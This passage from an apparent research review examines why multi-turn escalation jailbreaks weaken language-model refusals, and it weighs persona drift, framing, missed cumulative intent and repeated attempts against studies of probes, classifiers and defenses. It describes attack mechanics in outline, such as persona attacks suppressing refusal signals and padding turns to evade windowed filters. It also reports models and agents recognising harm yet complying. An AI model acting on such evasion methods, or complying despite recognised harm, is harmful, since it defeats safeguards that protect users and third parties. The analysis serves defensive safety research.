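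So when the probe labels an answer harmless after eight turns, the label may not mean what it meant after one. Two further results from Lampinen and colleagues fit an explanation based on persona better than one based on framing. The readings changed much less after the model had written an explicit science-fiction story than after a conversation in which it had played a part. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker, although both copies had the same conversation history. The part the model was playing seems to have mattered more than the subject. However, these experiments concern facts rather than harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about refusal.

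### Does the model recognize the harm and comply anyway?

The framing and persona views differ on whether a model could recognize the harm in a request before complying. A model misled by the framing shouldn't recognize it, whereas a model in another persona could. Testing this requires measuring recognition of harm separately from refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, developed such measures for three open models. At the last token of the user's request, the activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's message, the activations clustered mainly by whether the model refused. To check that the first measure concerned harm, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The models tended to answer yes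 when the activations were pushed along the harmfulness direction, but still answered no when they were pushed along the refusal direction.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same two measures to single-message attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. An attack that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place, while an attack that reworded the request suppressed the harm signal instead. Giving the model a persona and rewording the request therefore seem to be separate ways to get past its training, and escalation could use either.

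In models slightly newer than Llama 3, Husieva and Alvarez found a growing separation between harmful and harmless conversations, which looks more like the persona pattern. They conclude that escalation doesn't work by hiding harm from the model. They also found that merging each conversation into one user message generally made harmful conversations harder to distinguish, whereas the same change had made almost no difference to the harmful share in the Microsoft study.

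Both studies can be right because they measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the model's answer and compared it with single exchanges. Husieva and Alvarez looked at the end of the user's message and compared harmful conversations with harmless ones on matched topics. A long harmful conversation can differ clearly from a long harmless one and still look more like a harmless single exchange than a harmful one. A probe can also find a difference that has no effect on whether the model refuses.

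Probes trained on conversations do find useful information. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) trained probes on the change in activations from turn to turn, to catch users who coax private information out of an assistant over many turns. In a test on Qwen 2.5 32B, none of these users got past the probe, while 65% got past Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier. The paper also applied the method to five other models, including the newer Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemma 4 26B. The probe's success makes it more likely that the Microsoft probe missed a signal that was there, although breaches of privacy may be easier to detect than other kinds of harm.

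*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* comes closest to repeating the Microsoft result, though it tests a different signal, on Llama 3.1 8B. The detector calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make the model more likely to open its reply with agreement, and compares this with the pattern typical of harmful requests. It read only the user's messages, in 149 successful Crescendo attacks and 2,000 ordinary conversations. When it scored messages one at a time, a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. When it read three messages together, the figure fell to 31%.

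More context thus made the attacks look more innocent, as in the Microsoft study. But it also made attacks written by people harder to detect, with the same figure falling from 81% for single messages to 74% for all the messages together. The explanation offered is that harmless text dilutes the signal, which would be a weakness of the detector rather than evidence that the model had misunderstood the request. On Qwen2.5 7B, the detector did little better than chance even on the attacks written by people.

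Chua and colleagues also measured activations while the model wrote its reply, the stage at which the Microsoft study found little sign of harm. During the persona and rewording attacks, the harm signal was strong in the reply, even when it had been missing from the request. If the same is true of escalation, the model's activations do reflect the harm in its reply, and the Microsoft study's probe failed to detect it. Chua and colleagues didn't include escalation in this analysis, so the conflict between the two studies is unresolved.

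Models' answers, as well as probes, provide evidence that presentation matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) placed the same eight harmful answers in the model's context, either as behavior for it to continue or as documents from a third party. The two presentations differed by 30 to 32 percentage points in their effect on the model's later answers. This result fits both accounts, because a model that continues harmful behavior may have changed its persona as well as its view of the task.

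*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested models on harmful requests with and without access to software tools. Tool access weakened the refusal signal in four of five models, and a weak signal predicted unsafe actions. The signal doesn't fully explain the models' behavior, because removing it made two of them refuse more often. Still, tool access changed how the models handled harmful requests without any gradual buildup over a conversation, and framing explains that more easily than accumulated drift does.

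### What framing predicts for the four defenses

Truncation should work if it removes the turns that set up the harmless task, even if there are only one or two of them. Keeping just the turn before the final request could preserve much of the effect, given the sharp drop from one turn to two. An experimenter who deletes the whole history can test the framing view only through how they rewrite the final request. A request to expand the technical part of a pasted-in article keeps the framing, so it should get harmful answers far more often than a plain request for the same information, even though neither has any history.

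A classifier that reads the whole conversation sees the same misleading context as the chat model and may be misled in the same way. It might therefore do better if it saw only the final answer. If models instead fail to add up intent across turns, the classifier should do worse with only the final answer, because the earlier turns contain the evidence of intent. A fair comparison would require training the classifier on both short and long inputs.

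A summary should help only if it describes the request in new terms. A note that the user wants to finish a historical article would only repeat the conversation's framing. A literal description of what the reply would contain and what someone could do with it is close to the plain statement of the goal that consistently raised the harmful share. The summary shouldn't need to accuse the user of bad motives.

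If earlier turns change what the final request seems to be, multi-turn refusal training should teach the model to recognize harmful requests under the kinds of framing in its training data. A model trained on escalations through history and fiction would then remain more vulnerable to escalations through editing. Splitting the framing across turns should matter little, so training on conversations merged into single messages should protect the model almost as well as training on the original conversations. Over-refusal should appear mainly in harmless conversations about history, fiction and editing, because the model has learned to associate these tasks with harmful requests even though they are nearly always legitimate.

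## The view that the model fails to add up intent across turns

On this view, escalation works because the model judges only the latest turn, and each turn is acceptable by itself. A model could stay in its assistant character and interpret every request correctly, yet still miss the *cumulative intent*, which is the purpose that appears only when the turns are read together. Suppose someone asks how a common door lock works, when a certain street is quiet and how long the police take to arrive. A new resident could ask any one of these questions, but together they suggest a burglary.

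The model receives the whole conversation, so a failure to add up intent would have to come from how it uses the earlier turns. Safety training on single messages could be the cause, because it only rewards the model for judging requests one at a time.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formalizes the idea by distinguishing direct from cumulative harm. A message is directly harmful if its content alone amounts to a harmful intent. Harm is cumulative if several messages together entail a harmful intent that none of them entails alone.

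### A toy model of accumulating risk

In a toy model with invented numbers, a filter scores the risk of each turn separately, from 0 to 1, and blocks any turn that scores 0.5 or higher. If five turns score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, the filter blocks none of them.

Now read each risk as the probability that the turn serves a harmful purpose, and treat the turns as independent. The probability that at least one of them does is

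combined risk = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) ⋯ (1 − *r*ₜ).

| Turn | Risk of this turn | All turns so far | Last two turns only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.475 |

The combined risk passes 0.5 at turn 4 and reaches 0.68 at turn 5. A filter that combines only the last two turns ends at 0.475 and misses the escalation. An attacker can weaken such a filter further by inserting a harmless, unrelated request between each turn and the next, as in one test set from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. If the inserted requests have zero risk, the two-turn score never rises above 0.30, while the combined risk of the whole conversation still reaches 0.68.

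Averaging the turns' scores doesn't work either. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that a weighted average can never exceed the highest score, however long the attack goes on. He replaced the average with a formula that adds to the score when more turns look suspicious. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks, most of them assembled from known attack phrases, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of about 10,000 harmless conversations. But it caught none of the escalations in another collection, where the attackers used innocuous language, because his pattern matcher found nothing suspicious in the individual messages.

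Some harms arise only when facts are combined. In an example from *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent has to book a spa session for a client. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another states that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each fact has a risk of zero, so the formula also assigns zero risk to the combination. Recognizing the danger requires an inference from both facts together, which no method of adding separate scores can make.

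The toy model also can't distinguish a burglar from a journalist researching burglaries, because both could send the same five messages and the filter would give them the same five scores. The 0.68 is therefore not the probability that the user is hostile. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and each of the five messages is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from a researcher. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 1:999 to 32:999, so the probability that the user is an attacker is still only about 3%. If both kinds of user are equally likely to send the messages, the odds don't change.

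The combined risk also can't fall, so a long conversation will eventually look dangerous. If each turn has a risk of 0.05, the combined risk passes 0.5 at turn 14. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests how models treat harmless users whose questions look harmful, including users who later explain their purpose. An explanation adds information that the toy scores leave out, but an attacker can write the same explanation.

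### Not registering the intent and not acting on it

The model may fail to represent the purpose that the turns jointly reveal, or it may represent that purpose and still not refuse. Zhao and colleagues found separate signals for harm and refusal, which makes the second failure possible. They also describe the reverse case, in which a model refuses a prompt that it internally represents as harmless.

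These failures call for different defenses. If the model hasn't recognized the intent, a separate classifier, a written summary or something similar has to identify it. If the model has already recognized the intent, pointing it out may not help much. The model then needs training to refuse when it recognizes such intent, or a program that detects this recognition in its internal activity and blocks the reply.

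Zhou and colleagues' experiments on computer-use agents show both failures. They built 600 tasks like the spa booking and ran each in several versions. These tasks are not escalations, because the user means no harm, but the agent still has to combine facts from different places. Without written reasoning, the open-weight and general-purpose models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers carried out the harmful step in 71% to 92% of runs. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the rate for general-purpose models fell to between 1% and 22%. The models could evidently recognize that the combination was dangerous but hadn't inferred it from the pages.

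With written reasoning, agents carried out the harmful step in 18% to 52% of runs. In many of these runs, the agent had put the facts together. In 81% to 87% of DeepSeek's harmful runs, the conflict appeared in its reasoning before the agent confirmed the booking or order. The range was 50% to 69% for the other reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues checked. Claude and GPT models carried out the harmful step in at most 3.6% of runs, though for most of them this was partly because they left harmless tasks unfinished.

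### Signals inside the model

Husieva and Alvarez found that removing the conversation history generally made it harder to distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones using a chat model's activations. If those activations depended only on the latest message, removing the history should make no difference. The activations therefore reflect something about the conversation as a whole, though the model might not use that information to decide whether to refuse.

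*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* points the other way. In this study, Sheta and colleagues adapted GradSafe, a detector for single messages. Its score compares the gradient, the change in weights that would make the model begin its reply with "Sure", with the average for known harmful prompts:

score = cos(gradient for this text, average gradient for harmful prompts).

A score of 1 means the two point in the same direction. To score a conversation, Sheta and colleagues slid a window over the user's messages, scored the text in each position and kept the highest score. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, which is 50% for guessing.

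With a three-message window on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC for telling 537 human-written attacks from ordinary conversations was 98% when the ordinary conversations were synthetic, but 76% when they came from real users. The threshold that worked best on the synthetic conversations wrongly flagged 9% of them and 91% of the real ones. Real users role-play, discuss sensitive subjects and sometimes paste in text that looks like an attack, so innocent users like the researcher in the toy model are common.

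If signs of intent built up over a conversation, reading more of it should help a detector most when the conversation is long. But in conversations with seven or more user messages, scoring single messages gave an AUROC of 86%, while scoring all of them together gave 74%. The detector joined the messages into one text and scored it once instead of adding up separate scores, so the result doesn't rule out that adding would work.

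The detector's failure on successful Crescendo attacks could have explanations other than the model not registering the intent. The detector read only the user's messages, and in Crescendo much of the harmful content appears in the model's replies. The score also depends on what it would take to make the model say "Sure", so a model that recognized the harm but was about to comply might get a low score. A comparison with failed attacks would have helped separate these possibilities, but there wasn't one. On Qwen2.5 7B, reading the full history worked slightly better than reading single messages (59% against 56%), so the effect of context also depends on the model.

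The conflict with Husieva and Alvarez may arise because the teams used different examples of harm. GradSafe's reference comes from openly harmful single prompts, whereas Husieva and Alvarez also fitted a direction to complete conversations. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that when an agent acts unsafely although no message is harmful, the model's activations reflect the risk along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for harmful content. A detector built to find harmful content would then miss cumulative harm even if the activations reflected it. Sheta and colleagues did try a reference built from conversations, which didn't help, but they tested it on only 20 attacks and 20 ordinary conversations.

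Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, provide the closest real counterpart to the toy model. They looked at how an agent's activations change with each new message or tool result, measured how far each change goes in a direction associated with unsafe behavior, and added up the results:

*A*ₜ = (*h*₁ − *h*₀)·*u* + (*h*₂ − *h*₁)·*u* + ⋯ + (*h*ₜ₊₁ − *h*ₜ)·*u* = (*h*ₜ₊₁ − *h*₀)·*u*

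Here *h*₀ is the activation before the conversation starts, *h*ₜ₊₁ is the activation after the latest step and *u* is the unsafe direction. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on the first and latest activations. The model doesn't need to keep a separate tally, because its latest activation already contains whatever information the sum does.

On a benchmark that splits harmful tasks into permissible steps, this method caught every attack on all six open models and wrongly flagged 12% of harmless tasks. The models' activations therefore distinguish these attacks from ordinary work, although the researchers fitted the direction to examples from the same benchmark. On a second benchmark, where only about a quarter of the steps were harmful, a simple version of the method caught only 7% to 40% of attacks. In two Qwen models that the researchers examined closely, ordinary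 steps on average moved the activations away from the unsafe end, so the total fell during the task and masked the rise caused by the attack. Removing this ordinary movement from the direction raised the catch rate to between 60% and 85%.

When the system detected an attack, it told the agent that the requests were building towards an unsafe outcome and instructed it to decline. On the first benchmark, this cut the average attack success rate from 84% to 25%, but Qwen3 32B still went along with 53% of the attacks. A failure to recognize the intent is an unlikely explanation for those cases, because the model had been told the intent and ordered to refuse. The average drop doesn't show whether models had failed to recognize the intent or failed to act on it, because the reminder both states the danger and tells the model what to do. Wang and colleagues also counted any final reply without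 a refusal as a successful attack, which may overstate the remaining harm.

### Does hostile intent show early in the text?

In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) searched for early signs of an attack in the words of the conversation instead of the model's activations. They ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and converted each message into a list of numbers, using either word frequencies or a separate language model. They then treated each conversation as a path through the resulting space and measured properties such as the path's length, its directness and the timing of sudden jumps. A classifier using these measurements distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 99%.

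The number of turns accounted for nearly all of this. Failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations of at least six turns and cut each to six, the AUROC dropped to between 65% and 70%. It was 61% using only the first two turns.

They also estimated how much of the original result was due to length. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

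AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where *d* is the distance between the group averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 99.1% corresponds to a *d* of 3.35, and 70% to a *d* of 0.74. Independent contributions to *d* add as squares, so length accounts for (3.35² − 0.74²)/3.35², or about 95%.

The remaining signal reveals little about intent. The user was hostile in every conversation, so the classifier predicts whether an attack will succeed and can't show whether someone means harm. The attacks succeeded 48% to 81% of the time depending on the model, so the classifier may also partly be recognizing which model wrote the replies. The six-turn minimum excluded about seven in eight successful attacks because they had already ended. The text seems to contain a weak early sign of whether an attack will succeed, but the target model may not detect it.

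### The self-discrimination gap

Another way to test whether a model recognizes harm is to ask it. In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) disguised harmful requests as harmless tasks and gave 500 of them to seven models. Each model responded to the requests and, separately, judged whether they were harmful. Qwen2.5 72B judged all of them harmful but gave safe replies to only 21%. *SDGO* defines the *safety gap* as the share of requests where judgment and reply disagree, which includes requests that the model fails to recognize as harmful but answers safely.

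They then trained two smaller models to act on their own judgments. A model earns a reward of 1 for a safe reply to a request it judges harmful, and −1 for a harmful reply. For requests it judges safe, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. The model makes all these judgments itself. A further check penalizes safe replies that don't suit the request, so the model can't maximize its reward by refusing everything.

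| Model | Harmful replies | Judged harmful, answered harmfully | Judged safe, answered safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 81% | 62% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after training | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 34% | 21% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before training, about three quarters of Qwen's harmful replies and three fifths of Llama's were to requests that the model itself judged harmful. The rest were to requests it did not recognize as harmful, so both models failed more often to act on their judgment than to recognize harm. On a second set of requests, some with unfamiliar disguises, training cut Qwen's harmful replies from 51% to 3%. Both models' refusal rates on harmless XSTest prompts rose by four percentage points.

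Training Qwen only to judge requests had little effect on its behavior. Its harmful replies fell from 51% to 46%, and the share that it judged harmful but answered anyway rose from 28% to 30%. Adding the same training after the main training reduced harmful replies from 3% to 0%. Better recognition seems to improve safety only once the model has learned to act on what it recognizes.

However, asking a model whether a request is harmful directs its attention to harm, and it may never make that judgment while answering the request. The framing view predicts the same gap, because the question gives the model a different task from the one in the disguised request. The 100% figure doesn't show good judgment by itself, since all 500 requests were harmful and a model that called everything harmful would also score 100%. Each request was a single message, so the experiment couldn't test whether models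 add up intent over several turns.

Measurements taken while a model answers avoid the first problem. The 200 harmful prompts in *SafeDepth* (2026) were also single prompts. For 62 of them, the activations indicated danger partway through the model's processing, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

*When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (Kasu, Lukas and Poppi, 2026) studied actual conversations. Another model spent 15 turns trying to persuade three small reasoning models to provide dangerous information, and judges rated the reasoning and the visible answer separately. In one setting, Qwen 4B gave a harmful answer after safe reasoning in 13.8% of turns. Across all models and settings, the paper's counts imply that about 29% of harmful answers followed safe reasoning. Some of that reasoning explicitly called for a refusal, and these are the clearest cases of a model recognizing harm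 without acting on it. But the judges rated reasoning as unsafe only if it endorsed or planned something harmful, so reasoning in which the model never noticed the danger could also count as safe. The attacker also asked for dangerous information quite openly, so the models had little need to piece together its intent across turns.

The gap also depends on the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that open-weight models recognized a harm but gave guidance anyway in 4% of cases about trafficking and 79% of cases about surveillance. Part of this difference may reflect what companies train models to refuse. A model can judge a surveillance system to be wrong without having been trained to refuse to design one.

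### Predictions for the four defenses

If the model doesn't add up intent across turns, truncating the history should do little to restore refusal, because it removes evidence that the model wasn't using. The model should still refuse an openly harmful final request, even with the full history in place. A classifier trained to combine turns should catch escalations that the chat model misses, and should improve as it reads more of the conversation. A probe of the chat model's own activations should do much worse than the classifier, because those activations wouldn't represent the combined intent.

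If the model fails to add up intent across turns, an accurate summary of the conversation should restore most refusals, even if the summary doesn't tell the model to refuse. Summaries the model writes itself should be wrong mainly in the conversations where attacks succeed. Multi-turn refusal training should make the model better at identifying what a user is after. The harmless requests it wrongly refuses after that training should come from people like the journalist, whose questions together suggest the same purpose as an attacker's.

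If the model registers the intent but doesn't act on it, a probe should detect escalation about as well as a separate classifier, even in attacks that succeed. The model should also often describe the user's purpose correctly and then help anyway. A summary would therefore need to come with an instruction to refuse. Where the summary is placed may matter too, since Zhou and colleagues found that the same warning stopped agents far more often when it was in the user's instruction than when it was on a web page.

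In that case, refusal training should change the model's replies but leave its judgments about users' intent mostly unchanged. New over-refusal should appear mainly in conversations that the model had already misjudged as harmful but used to answer. Truncation should help only if the earlier turns keep the model from acting on its judgments, for example by drawing it into another persona. Even then, cutting those turns could remove the evidence of what the user wants.

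## The view that conversation itself adds little

A skeptic can explain much of the evidence without assuming that anything inside the model changes gradually. Someone who talks to a model for ten turns gets ten replies instead of one, and can use each reply to write a better message. Companies have also done much of their safety training on single messages, so models may refuse less reliably in any dialogue, even one that doesn't escalate.

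Repeated attempts would work even on a model whose training covered dialogues well, and a training gap would matter even if the user had only one attempt, so the evidence for each explanation needs to be checked separately.

### More attempts and more feedback

If *n* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that refuses 90% of the time will give in at least once in five attempts 41% of the time, and in ten attempts 65% of the time. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a version that doesn't need independence. If every turn has at least a chance *p* of producing an unsafe reply when no earlier turn has produced one, the chance of an unsafe reply somewhere in *n* turns is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

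In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attack succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% of the time with five. If all harmful goals were equally hard to achieve, at least one of five independent single-turn attempts would succeed 88% of the time, and the conversation would seem to have added nothing. But some goals are harder than others, so repeated attempts may succeed less often than that. For example, if a model always helped with 35% of goals and never with the rest, a hundred attempts at each goal would still succeed on only 35% of them.

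Real retries fall between these extremes. Song and colleagues ran several sets of scripted dialogues repeatedly. In five combinations of test set, model and judge, the first attempt succeeded 34% to 41% of the time. At least one of five attempts succeeded 50% to 78% of the time, whereas independent attempts would have done so 87% to 93% of the time. Plain repetition probably explains much of the increase in *AutoAdv* but not all of it. Feedback could explain the rest, because an attacker who sees why one message failed can write a better one, even if the model stays the same.

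Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *MT-JailBench* that capping retries, restarts and total messages lowered the success rates of three attack methods by 12 to 36 percentage points and changed those of two others by less than 8 points. The two methods that the cap barely affected both escalate gradually, which suggests that gradual steps do more than provide extra attempts. However, the cap allowed up to ten messages, so it reduced the advantage of repetition without removing it.

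### A gap in the training data

If models fail in dialogues because their safety training contained few dialogues, safety should drop as soon as a request arrives in one, and further turns should matter less. *SafeMT* (2025), which tested models that take both images and text, found more harmful replies in longer dialogues, up to eight turns. In ten models, the increase was largest between a single prompt and a two-turn dialogue. That early jump fits a training gap, although the later increases suggest that length matters too. *SaFeR-Steer* reports that models trained for safety on single messages look safe in single-message tests but do much worse in dialogues, and that training on dialogues improves both results.

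Li and colleagues provide a more direct test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 400 harmful requests, each with a safe reply and a harmful one, and used no dialogues. Before training, seven multi-turn attacks succeeded 60% of the time on average. Seven existing training methods left that figure between 59% and 62%, as expected if a training gap were the cause. But their own method, *TRACE* (unrelated to the work of the same name by Miah and colleagues), cut it to 27% using the same examples. It puts extra weight on the early words that lead towards a refusal, and discourages both selected words of the harmful reply and the words the model would be likely to use instead.

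Across five models, attacks succeeded 29% of the time after this training, compared with 52% for the best of the other methods on each model. The training also increased over-refusal, with Llama refusing 17% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 5%. With a different setting, Llama refused 12%, about the same as with one of the older methods, but attacks succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 59% with the older method. So a general reluctance to answer, at least on single messages, can't explain most of the improvement.

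The result supports the skeptic's view in one way, since a safeguard learned entirely from single messages carried over to conversations. The model became much safer even though this training included no dialogues, so their absence can't be the whole problem.

The training-gap explanation also only partly competes with the other views. It explains why nobody corrected a weakness, but not what the weakness is. A model with little safety training on dialogues might fail because it slips into another persona, misreads the task or doesn't consider the turns together.

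### How much of the conversation an attack needs

Once an attacker has found messages that work, some of the earlier ones may no longer matter. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) measured this by removing the user's earliest messages and sending the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation. The model wrote new replies to them.

Suppose the original conversation reached a harmfulness score *v* at turn *j*, and a run with only the last *k* messages reaches *v*ₖ. The *effective horizon* is

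*H* = the smallest *k* for which *v*ₖ ≥ *v* − *ε*,

where *ε* is a small permitted loss. Dividing *H* by *j* gives the *effective-horizon ratio*. If the last two messages of a five-turn attack work as well as all five, the horizon is 2 and the ratio is 0.4. For five turns, the ratio can range from 0.2, when the last message is enough, to 1, when the attack needs every message.

Wei and colleagues applied this to two automated attack methods, one aimed at Llama 3.3 70B and the other at Llama 3.1 8B. For the 70B model, 111 successful five-turn attacks had an average ratio of 0.51, so two or three of the five messages were typically enough. Two-turn attacks had average ratios of 0.73 on the 70B model and 0.68 on the 8B model. A two-turn attack has a ratio of 0.5 if it needed only the last message and 1 if it needed both, so these averages imply that 54% of the attacks on the 70B model and 64%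 of those on the 8B model needed only the last message.

The division into turns may matter even less than the earlier text. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *One-Shot is Enough* that dialogues condensed into a single message often keep their effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues also merged escalations into single messages, and most still produced harmful answers. However, a condensed message keeps much of the earlier text, so these results don't show that a model would give the same answer without that text.

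Five-turn attacks still needed about half their messages. If the earlier turns did nothing, the attacks should need only their last message, a ratio of 0.2. This counts against the skeptic's view but does not refute it, because an attack may need earlier messages only because its last message refers back to them. The ratio would then be higher than 0.2 even if those messages did nothing to weaken refusal.

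Chance pushes the ratio the other way, because testing several lengths gives the attack several attempts, and one lucky short run is enough to make the horizon short. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs could give more robust estimates. Suppose, as an invented example, that each length gets one run, all five messages together succeed 90% of the time, and any shorter run succeeds 30% of the time. The full history then triples the chance of success, yet at least one of the four shorter runs would work in 76% of cases, and the average ratio would be 0.54.

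If every run succeeded 30% of the time whatever its length, so that the earlier messages made no difference, the average ratio would be 0.46. The measured 0.51 lies between these two figures, so we can't tell from it whether the history matters a great deal or not at all.

Both averages leave out cases in which no run works, because the horizon is then undefined. Such cases would make up 2% of the total if the history triples the chance of success and 17% if it makes no difference, so counting them would help distinguish these possibilities. The same invented percentages give a ratio of 0.84 for two-turn attacks if the history matters and 0.71 if it doesn't. The measured ratios of 0.73 and 0.68 are closer to 0.71, but other percentages would give other ratios. Running each length many times would be far more informative than either the count or the ratios.

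Even a reliable short horizon wouldn't mean that the early turns were useless to the attacker. The attacker may need the model's early replies to work out what to ask later, even if the later requests would work without those replies in the context. An attack's success rate reflects both this search and the effect of the messages it finds, while the effective horizon covers only the effect of the messages once they are found.

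### Do conversations work better than single messages?

Song and colleagues compared conversations of two to six turns with single messages about the same harmful aims. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. The team gave both formats one attempt and wrote all the user's messages in advance, so neither retries nor feedback from the model under test can explain the difference.

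The comparison is poorly matched in other ways. A separate attack generator wrote the single messages, while the conversations came largely from generators that the team retrained several times on successful attacks. The team also kept a newly generated conversation only if it succeeded in at least 75% of trials across several models and judges, and the paper describes no such selection for the single messages. The gap may therefore show only that the team picked stronger conversations. The largest gain by category, 44.8 percentage points, comes from the five categories where single messages did worst, and choosing categories that way exaggerates the difference.

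A smaller experiment in the same paper used 50 harmful prompts from another collection. The generators turned the prompts into conversations without further training, and the paper does not mention selecting any for success.

| Model | Original single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
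| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The conversations still did better, but by only 3 to 13 percentage points. On Llama, the longest conversations did worse than those of medium length. An 8% success rate on 50 single messages is only four successes. These figures also compare the original prompts with text written by a trained attack generator, so part of the gain may come from better writing.

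A fairer test would give one attacker the same number of messages under two conditions. In one, the model reads the whole conversation. In the other, the model reads only the latest message, but the attacker still sees every reply. The attacker also knows about this limit and can write messages that make sense on their own. If the success rates are equal, the conversation helps the attacker only by providing more attempts and feedback. If the attacker succeeds more often when the model reads the whole conversation, the difference would have to come from the history the model reads.

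Until someone runs that test, Salmani and Lewis's results from long conversations are the hardest for the skeptic to explain. If each turn were an independent attempt with a fixed chance of failure, the share of safe replies would have stayed level, but it fell steeply. Feedback could explain some of the fall, because the simulated user could learn from earlier replies, and a message that looks safer to a classifier may also be more effective. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so some later failures may have occurred because models were continuing what they had already begun, which would itself be an effect of the history.

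Safeguards can also weaken without anyone trying to defeat them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that safeguards are sometimes less reliable in long interactions. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A deliberate search for wording that gets past the safeguards is an unlikely cause when the user is in distress. But long conversations contain more replies that could go wrong, and OpenAI gives no failure rate per reply.

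If conversation only gave an attacker more attempts, a model that became less safe on single messages should also become less safe in conversation. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. Single-message and multi-turn safety therefore seem partly separate, although small differences between the test sets could produce the same pattern.

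### What a short horizon means for the other views

If persona drift accumulates slowly over a conversation, an attack should fail without its early turns, and its ratio should be close to 1. The two-turn attacks that needed only their last message did not depend on drift across turns. Fast drift remains possible, since Ding and colleagues found that some models had already drifted at the first step of a programming session. The attacks also had at most five turns, so they provide little evidence about drift over fifty.

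Framing can more easily explain escalation that depends mostly on the last few turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the model's activations usually changed most when they added just the turn before the final request. A late message can also repeat the framing, for example by mentioning the article or story the user claims to be writing, so removing the earlier turns would leave the misleading task in place.

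A failure to add up intent across turns can't explain the attacks in which the last message was enough, because the model gave a harmful answer to that message alone. The attacks that needed more of the history are also harder to explain this way. If the model ignores the evidence of intent in earlier turns, removing those turns shouldn't make an attack fail, unless the last message refers back to them or the shorter runs failed by chance.

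### What to expect from the four defenses

If conversation adds little, truncating the history should restore few refusals, as long as the final request keeps its wording and makes sense alone. An attacker who sees every reply should also keep succeeding against a model that reads only the latest message. If an experimenter also replaces the final request with a blunt version, refusals may return because of the new wording rather than the missing history.

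A classifier that reads one message at a time should catch nearly as many escalations as one that reads the whole conversation, if both are trained on similar messages and raise the same number of false alarms. Wei and colleagues found that a classifier learned about as well from rewards for the current turn alone, but it still read the earlier turns. Limiting attempts should also help. *THRD* does this by refusing every turn after the first refusal, and this rule blocked most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

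If this view is right, intent summarization should work about equally well whether the model summarizes the whole conversation or only the final request. If the summary helps only when it covers the earlier turns, those turns contain something important that the final request lacks, and the view is wrong about that escalation.

The two parts of the skeptical view differ most in what they predict about multi-turn refusal training. If the problem is a training gap, training on a modest number of dialogues should greatly improve refusals, even against unfamiliar kinds of escalation, because the model mainly has to learn that its usual rules also apply in conversation. If the problem is repeated attempts and feedback, training on single messages with equally varied wording should work about as well as training on dialogues. Either kind of training could make each attempt less likely to succeed,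 but persistent attackers would still get through. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes fifty independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

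## Does removing or replacing the conversation history restore refusal?

Deleting the whole history restores the model's original behavior whichever account is right, so the experiments that help decide between the accounts are those that keep some of the history or replace it. A developer can tell the model to ignore the history, cut part of it, or replace it with a summary or a fresh statement of the task. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman) compares all of these, but in models that had been pressured into giving wrong answers to factual questions. The evidence about refusal itself is more limited.

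### Recovering from pressure towards a wrong answer

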